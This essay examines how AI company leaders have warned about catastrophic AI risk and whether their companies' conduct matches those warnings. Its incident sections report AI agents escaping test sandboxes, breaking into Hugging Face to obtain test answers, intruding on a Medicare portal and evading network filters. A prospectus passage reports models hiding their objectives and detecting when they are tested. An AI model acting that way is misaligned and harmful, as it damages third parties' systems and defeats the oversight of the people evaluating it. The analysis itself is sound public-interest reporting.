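Two weeks before the statement appeared, Altman testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 claim that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal guessed that Altman had been thinking of jobs, and Altman talked about jobs in his answer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, objected that Altman had still not told the senators what he feared most. Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and added that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

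That answer could describe anything from mass unemployment to human extinction. Altman was much more specific about remedies. He proposed a government agency to license the most capable models, along with safety standards and independent audits, and he suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape. He did not tell the senators how bad he thought things could get, though nobody in the room was better placed to do so. He gave even his vague answer only after another witness prompted him.

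Amodei showed two months later that a leader could say more. He told the same subcommittee that within two to three years AI might supply the missing knowledge that keeps most people from making biological weapons. He gave a danger, a mechanism and a date, and he recommended testing models before release. His warning could also be checked later. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to such weapons. The attempts don't prove that the models would have supplied the missing knowledge, but they lend his warning some support. However, he was warning about people misusing AI, and warnings about losing control of AI didn't become as detailed until much later.

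### Amodei's two essays

In January 2026 Amodei gave a detailed warning in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words. He wrote that he wanted "to map out the risks" and begin a "battle plan" against them. The essay's central image is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel laureate, working together at machine speed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised the danger as civilisation-level damage unless people intervene quickly and well. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the remedies were more worth reading than the warnings.

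The essay was weaker on likelihood and reach. Amodei explicitly declined to say how likely the dangers were, and the essay's 20,000 words take about an hour and a half to read, so most people would have learned of the warning only from someone else's summary.

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, was about a fifth as long and much more pointed. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable version of OpenAI's swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators in each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination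 between governments.

This is by far the best of the leaders' warnings, but it gives a date for one danger and a probability for another. The six to twelve months apply to a hijacked internet, which would be a disaster but not extinction, and he wrote only that a swarm "could" do it. His 25% applied to things going "really, really badly", with no date. The meaning of that figure has also changed in retelling. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) puts Amodei's estimate at between 10% and 25% and describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which is more exact than his own phrase.

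Six to twelve months is also very little notice for a government. Amodei wrote that he had not called for a slowdown sooner because the idea "made little sense" in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, he argued, so researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

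That may be right about pausing research in 2023, but it doesn't apply to preparation. A town has no reason to evacuate three years before its dam might fail, but it could use that time to build a road out. A leader who foresaw in 2023 that a slowdown might be necessary could have asked governments to start on the tools that *Pacing the Frontier* requested three years later. Amodei did call for regulation from 2023 onwards, so he deserves some credit for trying. He could also have told the public plainly that he thought it was too early to slow down and what would change his mind.

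### The United Nations and the missing numbers

On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said. Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). They were speaking to the people with the most power to respond, and both made requests. Amodei wanted countries to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, and to set common standards for testing. Altman asked for international standards, quick and accurate reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

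Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, replied that the Council could not ignore the two men "because they are right". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures. A government can understand a warning and still decline to act on it, so American reluctance doesn't make this warning a bad one. But a minister deciding between Miliband's and Kratsios's positions would want to know how large the risk was, and the widely quoted sentences gave no indication of that beyond the word "could".

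Other leaders have been more forthcoming in conversation. Musk said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%, and that he thought the good outcomes outweighed the bad. Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that he had no figure because one would suggest a precision that doesn't exist, though the risk was "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. His reason is a better argument for giving a wide range than for giving no figure, since "non-zero" could mean one in a billion.

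| Speaker and occasion | Danger | Stated likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Signers of the 2023 statement | Extinction | None |
| Altman, US Senate, May 2023 | "Significant harm to the world" | None |
| Musk, interview, March 2024 | AI ends humanity | 10–20% |
| Hassabis, podcast, July 2025 | Catastrophe from AI | "Non-zero" |
| Amodei, interview, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
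| Amodei, essay, January 2026 | Civilisation-level damage | Expressly none |
| Amodei, essay, September 2026 | A swarm takes over the internet in 6–12 months | "Could" |
| Altman, UN, September 2026 | Losing control of the future | "Could" |

The leaders gave figures only in interviews. In prepared texts, where they had time to explain what a number meant and how little evidence supported it, they preferred "could". Coxon and Hubinger, members of their staff with far less authority, did better by each giving both a figure and a time period. The leaders' position did not put them at a disadvantage in this part of a warning, because a rough estimate requires no power over the company and reveals no secrets.

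### What Anthropic told investors

American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to publish a prospectus describing what could go wrong. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic's risk section takes up 93 pages, compared with about 38 for SpaceX, which owns xAI. OpenAI filed confidentially (CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), so what it tells investors can't yet be compared with what Altman told the UN.

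Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It said its models write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into its successors. It added that the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, which may make it harder for Anthropic to measure how well aligned they are. The models may also detect when someone is testing them, which Anthropic called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026)).

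Mills calls the document unusually candid. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot". The two judgments are compatible, because most of the 69,800 words concern matters such as computing contracts, lawsuits and the loss of key staff. A company also has a legal incentive to list every risk it can think of, so investors can infer little from the list about how probable the company thinks each risk is.

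Most of what Anthropic told investors matches what it has told everyone else, but the emphasis differs on one important point, recursive self-improvement. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that it is the core business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. These positions are compatible if Anthropic is careful enough. Still, someone who read only the essay would think that Anthropic might decide against recursive self-improvement, while the prospectus alone would give the impression that it has little choice but to pursue it.

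Anthropic also gave investors a different kind of warning in its IPO filing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the company counted each harm as a possible cost to its shareholders and left out the harm its products might do to other people. He proposes that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", and notes that it is already a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Anyone can download the prospectus, but it is 240,000 words long and would take around 17 hours to read. It can only help readers decide whether to buy shares, and those who decline will still be exposed to the risk.

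Anthropic raised $81.3 billion despite the warning in its prospectus, and the shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day (Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026)). Investors may still have believed the warning. Extinction would make every other investment worthless too, so even someone who thought it quite likely would have no financial reason to prefer a different share. A prospectus is therefore a poor place to warn about extinction, however frank the wording.

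### Whether the warnings are marketing

The most common complaint about all these warnings is that they are advertisements. Ortutay observes that AI's enormous risk and potential are together, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay also read as a "positioning statement". At the UN, right after saying that AI could endanger humanity as a whole, Amodei told the Council that Anthropic believed it had "the best track record in the industry" for preventing such risks. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the companies treated Coxon's resignation as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders.

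The fears probably did not begin as advertising. When Altman wrote the sentence that Blumenthal read out, OpenAI did not yet exist and he had no AI product to sell. But a sincere belief can turn out to be good for business, and people who hold it may then repeat it both because they believe it and because it helps them commercially.

The motive behind a warning is hard to establish, so its content is a better guide. A more complete warning makes a worse advertisement, because giving the odds or telling people how to restrain the industry does not help a company sell its products. By this standard, "AI could be a risk to humanity, and we have the best track record" is close to a sales pitch. Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests does not resemble one, particularly as one of the models took over an administrator's account and looked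 at somebody's personal information. The law punishes companies that leave such things out of a prospectus, so legal obligation may partly explain the disclosure. Anthropic also told investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", so such statements carry legal risk even for a company that profits from a reputation for candour.

### Whether they distract from present harms

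Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a different criticism in September 2026, arguing that talk of existential risk pushes aside existing dangers. She pointed out that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people. In her view, Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing unproven threats than surveillance, warfare or the environmental effects of data centres.

Hendrycks had tried to answer this objection in 2023 by saying that society must address both immediate and existential risks, and he named misinformation and malicious use among the immediate ones. Some experimental evidence supports him. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. People who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried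 about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation and other present harms.

The experiments measured what people worried about just after reading a headline, whereas Shoker is concerned with what companies talk about and how governments use ministers' limited time. Chakravorti's register of AI risks, built with Oxfam, gives some idea of which harms can be overlooked. Its 103 entries include people in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud and Kenyan workers who had to label traumatic material. He found that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned over-reliance on AI once and did not mention the loss of workers' skills.

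Shoker's objection widens what leaders have to warn about, but it gives them no reason to keep quiet about extinction. Hallam can only estimate the chance that AI will kill everyone, but may know exactly how many customers have reported harm from the current product, or what an army is using it for. A chief executive who talks freely about the speculative danger and says nothing about the documented ones leaves out the part of the warning with the best evidence.

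### Whether they cause panic or encourage rivals

A warning can also make a danger worse. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had helped write, telling President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested. The letter helped to start the American programme that built the bomb. Similarly, a government that hears that AI is powerful enough to seize control of the internet may decide that it must get that AI first. Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead.

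The comparison is imperfect, because very few people knew in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible, whereas every large government already knows that AI is valuable. Another speech about its power therefore adds little to the temptation to build it. A leader can also tell governments that the builders do not know how to control it, which makes winning the race look less attractive. Leaders should be careful about which of these two messages they emphasise, because saying that whoever builds AI will rule the world encourages rivals.

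The autumn of 2026 was a fair test of whether warnings cause panic. Coxon's posts, two speeches to the Security Council and a prospectus that mentioned existential risk did not start a rush out of AI, and within ten weeks investors were eager to buy Anthropic's shares. Fear does the most damage when people don't know what to do about it, which is a reason to tell them what they can do, such as which law to ask their representatives for, and to give honest odds to people who might otherwise think doom is certain.

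### Whether people stop listening

The September warnings bored some of their audience. The blogger Reece (2026) wrote "Yawn" when he read about Anthropic's draft prospectus, put the risk to humanity at 0%, and said he was "so burned out on the extreme rhetoric". One blogger's reaction proves little, but there is good evidence from other fields that false alarms lead to deaths. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where forecasters had recently issued more false alarms.

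Unlike a tornado warning, a forecast of extinction loses little credibility after several quiet years. Suppose the true risk is 10% per decade, spread evenly. The chance of surviving the three and a half years after the 2023 statement would then be about 96%. Someone who initially thought a risk of 10% per decade and a risk of zero were equally likely should lower the probability of the first from 50% to about 49%. Reece's weariness is understandable, but survival since 2023 is almost no reason to think the warnings were wrong.

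Most people don't do this calculation, and leaders can't expect them to. A vague alarm makes the problem worse because nobody can show that it was mistaken, so a speaker can repeat it for decades without learning anything or earning trust. Leaders can do better by making some predictions that could prove wrong and announcing when they do. Amodei fears a swarm that could take over the internet, and his forecast can be checked between March and September 2027. If outside evaluators find by then that no model comes close to that ability, he should report it as prominently as he published the forecast.

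## What the companies did and what a gap between words and conduct shows

Nobody can check Amodei's forecast about the internet until next spring, but much of what the companies have done since 2023 is already public. It is fair to compare the companies' conduct with their leaders' warnings, because leaders can change what they are warning about and their engineers mostly can't. If Hallam says the industry is moving too fast, people will check whether Hallam's company has slowed down, but nobody expects the industry to slow down soon after Moss says the same thing.

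### What they asked lawmakers for

Eight days after asking the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days. In June, Time magazine published documents from 2022 in which OpenAI urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high-risk" in themselves. A company worried about human extinction could still oppose that classification, because the Act's high-risk category was meant for uses such as screening job applicants. But someone who saw only the lobbying would not have expected OpenAI's chief executive to sign a statement about extinction within a year.

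California's Senate Bill 1047 was a better test, because it dealt directly with catastrophes. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them over catastrophic harm. Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

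More than 100 current and former employees of frontier AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill, including some whose employers were lobbying against it. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and wrote, "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it." Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In this case, the researchers who signed acted more consistently with the warnings than most of their leaders did.

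Leaders can also spend sums on politics that few engineers could afford. Leading the Future, a political action committee that wants a single national framework in place of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife gave it $25 million that year. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

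OpenAI has since been more specific about the rules it would accept. Its June 2026 blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan (2026) in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. This fits the company's earlier argument that the federal government should set the rules.

Anthropic's record is better, but not perfect. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that the company had been circulating privately in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei wrote in his November essay that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor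 rather than a ceiling", a passage that *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval. Either the criticism changed the company's position or the draft had expressed it badly.

### Safety policies and who can change them

The leaders of an AI company can rewrite its safety promises. In its first safety policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In the third version, in February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what rivals did. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors pressed ahead.

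OpenAI made a similar allowance in April 2025, when it revised its *Preparedness Framework* to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework also lets the company's leadership reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a commitment it had made at a summit in Seoul. Google denied the accusation.

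Anthropic can fairly say that it changed its promise openly, before having to break it. But the new versions allow the companies to do less when rivals are being reckless, which is when the public most needs such a promise.

One of these policies did have an effect in August 2026. OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had critical cyberattack abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release, so the company slowed work on Astra until it had them.

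### The pauses

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI was also doing much more monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

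A second pause followed in September. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training environment found a gap in the network filters and used it to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. On 25 September the company announced that it had paused training of its latest models and would not restart the run involved. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes its promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also said it expected to have to pause again.

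Anthropic took similar steps after reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and finding three in which its models had escaped onto the internet. It moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some training environments and paused nonessential training, as 北京商报 also reports.

These measures took both companies time and money. They also came after accidents, which makes them weaker evidence of foresight, and OpenAI's customers could still use ChatGPT as usual. Neither company fell behind. In mid-November Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which had just set a record above the earlier trend. By this measure progress had not slowed, although Amodei had written two months before that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Much of the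 work on Fable 5.2 was probably already done when he wrote that, and he had said that limits on the pace would need coordination across the industry.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

In September, Anthropic committed to using outside evaluators whether or not other companies did the same. Amodei wanted them to check whether the company followed its safety practices and to report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

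Karpf objects that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He imagines an evaluator at a desk in Anthropic's office, earning a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn, and eventually applying for a job there. He compares this arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. METR's published table of what Anthropic had redacted is a partial answer, since it shows that an evaluator can at least tell the public that something is missing. But if the evaluators are there at Hallam's invitation, Hallam can ask them to leave, and only a law would change that.

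President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Trump called it morally binding, but it created no legal requirements. Brockman signed for OpenAI, alongside Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to which the other three report. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

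Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said it showed the companies "accepting responsibility". If the companies comply fully, outsiders will know much more. But the accord does not require anyone to publish the auditors' findings, and a company that ignores it would face only embarrassment.

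### Hugging Face, July 2026

The summer's incidents tested whether the companies would give a simpler kind of warning. A company whose software has broken into someone's computers should tell the owner, whatever one believes about the risk of extinction.

In July OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws. For the test, it removed some of their usual safeguards and confined them to a system that could reach the internet only to install software packages. OpenAI (2026) says the models found a previously unknown flaw in this system and got onto the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its servers to get them.

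The intrusion took place over the weekend of 11 July. When Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, it had already reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI publicly named its own models on 21 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face got confirmation only that week. OpenAI has said its security team noticed the activity internally, but it gave no date in its July account. So it is unclear how much of the ten days OpenAI spent finding out what had happened and how much deciding what to say.

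OpenAI then disclosed more, but gradually. Two days after the announcement, Brockman dodged journalists' questions (Fortune, 2026). On 28 July the company added that its models had also used exposed passwords or keys to enter a few accounts on other services. It published a technical report on 26 August, the same day two outside research firms published theirs. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some matters remained undisclosed.

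The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees emailed top executives about the problem months before the incidents. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on problems that people report. If the story is right, the employees did what a duty to warn requires inside a company, and the executives knew about the problem and, unlike the employees, had the authority to fix it.

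### The Medicare portal, June 2026

On 18 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026).

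OpenAI discovered the break-in in mid-August, while reviewing its models' earlier activity. It told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, about four weeks after the discovery and 84 days after the break-in. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) describes the notice as a five-paragraph email to a public inbox, signed "Best". Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

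The company said it had wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner. A company can reasonably finish an investigation before giving a full account, but it shouldn't delay a warning until then. The agent had found a way to run instructions on the agency's server without a password. If the flaw was still there in August, anyone else who found it could have used it during the four weeks when OpenAI knew and the agency didn't.

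Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister, met Altman earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have heard of it. But a chief executive about to meet a government should ask staff whether the company has anything to tell it, so the duty to find out applies here. The agency was also slow. Its staff read the email on 11 September, told Australia's cyber-intelligence service four days later, and contacted OpenAI for details only on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also found evidence of delays in Canberra in the officials' emails and texts.

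Anthropic did better in at least one respect. Two of the organisations its models had broken into learned of it only when Anthropic told them. OpenAI improved too. In mid-September it introduced a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and disclosed six more incidents (The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026)). When it found that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites over the summer, it alerted the agencies and the public while still investigating.

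David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's framework for handling risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model releases. He resigned, and wrote in The Atlantic in October that the company rushed from one launch to the next without the caution he thought necessary. 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026) quotes him as saying that the era of trial and error is over and that AI laboratories should copy the layered protections of aviation and nuclear power.

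### Studies that score the companies

Incidents make a poor sample, because the public hears mostly about failures. Three studies have tried to measure conduct more systematically.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, checked whether large companies publicly acknowledge the risks of AI. They gathered 539 annual reports and other documents, mostly in early 2026, from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. A language model marked each passage that acknowledged any of 24 risks, and people checked its classifications. The team then compared the results with ratings from its earlier survey of 272 experts on who is responsible for each risk.

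Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that experts held them responsible for than other risks. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the largest 100 companies, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment. None of the 100, which include Alphabet and Meta, acknowledged the danger of companies racing to build AI at the expense of safety. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample because neither was publicly listed at the time. A company may also manage a risk well without writing about it. But the results suggest that when Hassabis signs a statement about extinction, investors won't necessarily find the same concern in the reports of Alphabet, which owns his company.

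*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping an earlier set of eight voluntary commitments, made to the Biden administration starting in July 2023. The average score was just over half, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Because the scores measure disclosure, they are weak evidence of how good a company's security is, and OpenAI's first place did not prevent what happened a year later. The accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so there is reason to expect equally uneven results.

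The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for much tighter limits on AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or lower. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI smarter than people. The institute chose the indicators and is not neutral. Even so, the low marks for existential safety are consistent with Hubinger's admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

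### The charge against the leaders

Many critics draw a simple conclusion from this record. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The leaders believe that AI could kill everyone.
2. By building it, they make this more likely.
3. Anyone who really believed this would stop.
4. So either the leaders don't believe it, or they are doing something terribly wrong.

The evidence for the first premise is fairly good, at least for some leaders. Altman was writing about the danger before OpenAI existed, and colleagues confirmed Coxon's account of private fears. The third premise is weak because conduct that doesn't match a belief doesn't show that the belief is fake. Plenty of smokers believe that cigarettes kill, and a person can go on doing something dangerous out of ambition, habit or a belief that it serves a greater good. The leaders may still be acting wrongly even if their beliefs are sincere,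 but that accusation depends on the second premise, which they dispute with the race argument.

The crude version of that argument is that if we don't build it, somebody else will. Such an excuse would cover everyone equally, as Thompson pointed out about officials. Amodei makes a stronger argument. Several companies and countries can build powerful AI, he writes, so one company's withdrawal would not prevent it. The danger depends on how carefully people build it. A careful company near the front can publish safety techniques for others to adopt, attract staff who care about safety and press rivals to match it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". It could then lower the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". He thinks stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because the benefits are great and authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

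Amodei admits that although the strategy works best for the leading company, "being ahead also accelerates the field." Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic. If Anthropic's research and example cut this by six percentage points and its effect on the race adds four, the chance falls to 18%. If they cut it by four and the effect on the race adds six, it rises to 22%. Nobody has measured either effect, so sincere people can disagree about whether Anthropic should exist.

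Mowshowitz thinks the balance is probably bad. He says Anthropic's race to superintelligence leads others to race too, while its idea of the "top" is still "woefully inadequate". He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can pull others upward from second place. Amodei replies that the pull is weaker from there. He must then show that the extra pull from being first is worth the extra speed, which is harder than showing that Anthropic does some good.

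History partly supports Mowshowitz. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what Google might do with its lead. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic to develop AI more carefully. Each group may have been right to worry about the company before it, but the result was three frontier companies instead of one.

Coxon objects that private companies should not be making this decision alone, and that objection would hold even if Amodei had the numbers right. A surgeon who is sure that an operation will help still needs the patient's consent, and the companies do not have the consent of the eight billion people their decision affects. Amodei could answer that stopping would also affect people who had no say, including patients waiting for cures. That is true, but putting people in danger usually requires a better reason than failing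 to benefit them.

Karpf doubts that the race is about safety. He calls the current competition for customers and investors "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes" and says Anthropic is winning it. He does not want companies to design the rules for their own industry, however good their leaders' intentions.

Leaders who make the race argument can be tested by their lobbying. If a company keeps going only because its rivals would, it should welcome a law that slows them all down. By this standard, OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 counts heavily against it, because the bill would have bound its competitors too. Anthropic's late and lukewarm support is a little better. Amodei's November proposals, which include legal limits on the pace of development, are what one would expect from somebody who believes the argument. According to ABC News, OpenAI's representatives say it has discussed a pause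 with Anthropic and Google. The companies have a fair excuse for some of the delay, since Trump has said that the United States will not be "putting on brakes".

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, so insincere people can make it as easily as sincere ones. Suppose we know only that, of 100 company leaders, 50 sincerely fear AI and 50 pretend to. If all 100 say that AI could kill everyone, we should still think each one has a 50% chance of being sincere.

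Now suppose some of the leaders do something expensive, such as delaying a profitable model for six months. If 60% of the 50 sincere leaders and only 10% of the 50 insincere ones would do this, then 30 sincere and 5 insincere leaders delay. The probability that a leader who delays is sincere is 30/35, or about 86%. The cost matters only because it deters insincere leaders. If 40% of them would delay too, perhaps to avoid a lawsuit, the probability falls to 30/50, or 60%.

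The accord is almost no evidence of what its signers believe, since Huang, who calls fears about AI "science fiction", signed the same page as Amodei. OpenAI's pauses are better evidence, but a company that cared only about its reputation might also pause after its agents had attacked strangers' computers. Anthropic's commitment to let in evaluators who can embarrass it is perhaps stronger evidence, because Anthropic made it before anyone required it.

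Costly acts can also be difficult to interpret. Karpf faulted Amodei for not delaying Anthropic's share listing. Altman, whom Karpf trusts less, did delay OpenAI's listing, but OpenAI was also seeking private funding, so it is hard to say how much the delay cost.

Coxon's resignation was a sacrifice of a kind any researcher can make. A leader can show sincerity without resigning, but only by giving up something that an insincere leader would keep. Even that is evidence only of sincerity, and a sincere leader can still be mistaken about the danger, or right about it but wrong to keep building.

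### Why people dislike hypocrites

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and colleagues, 2017) may explain some of the anger at the leaders. It argues that people dislike hypocrites because someone who condemns a wrong seems to be promising not to commit it. In the paper's experiments, condemning bad behaviour convinced people of the speaker's own good conduct more than saying "I don't do that" did. People also judged hypocrites more harshly than those who had simply lied about their behaviour.

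In another of the studies, participants did not judge hypocrites negatively if the hypocrites admitted to doing what they condemned. Admitting to an unrelated fault did not help. So Hallam would gain little by confessing that the company has made mistakes, but saying "We are racing, and racing is dangerous" might earn forgiveness. Amodei's remark that being ahead accelerates the field is an admission of this kind. His call for a slower industry would send a false signal if he let people think that Anthropic had already slowed down.

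The participants were judging everyday wrongs, and might be less forgiving of someone who admitted to endangering their children. How much people resent a leader also doesn't settle what that leader owes them. A leader who admits to hypocrisy deceives nobody, but the admission doesn't make the training run any less dangerous.

### The Berg letter

Some scientists have warned about risky research and stopped doing it at the same time. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in Science about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying the altered genes might spread disease. They said they would not do two kinds of experiment until the hazards had been better assessed, and asked scientists everywhere to join them. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make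 toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

Scientists generally complied. In February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume. The signers were among the leading people in the field, and several ran laboratories that would otherwise have done the experiments, which made their sincerity hard to doubt.

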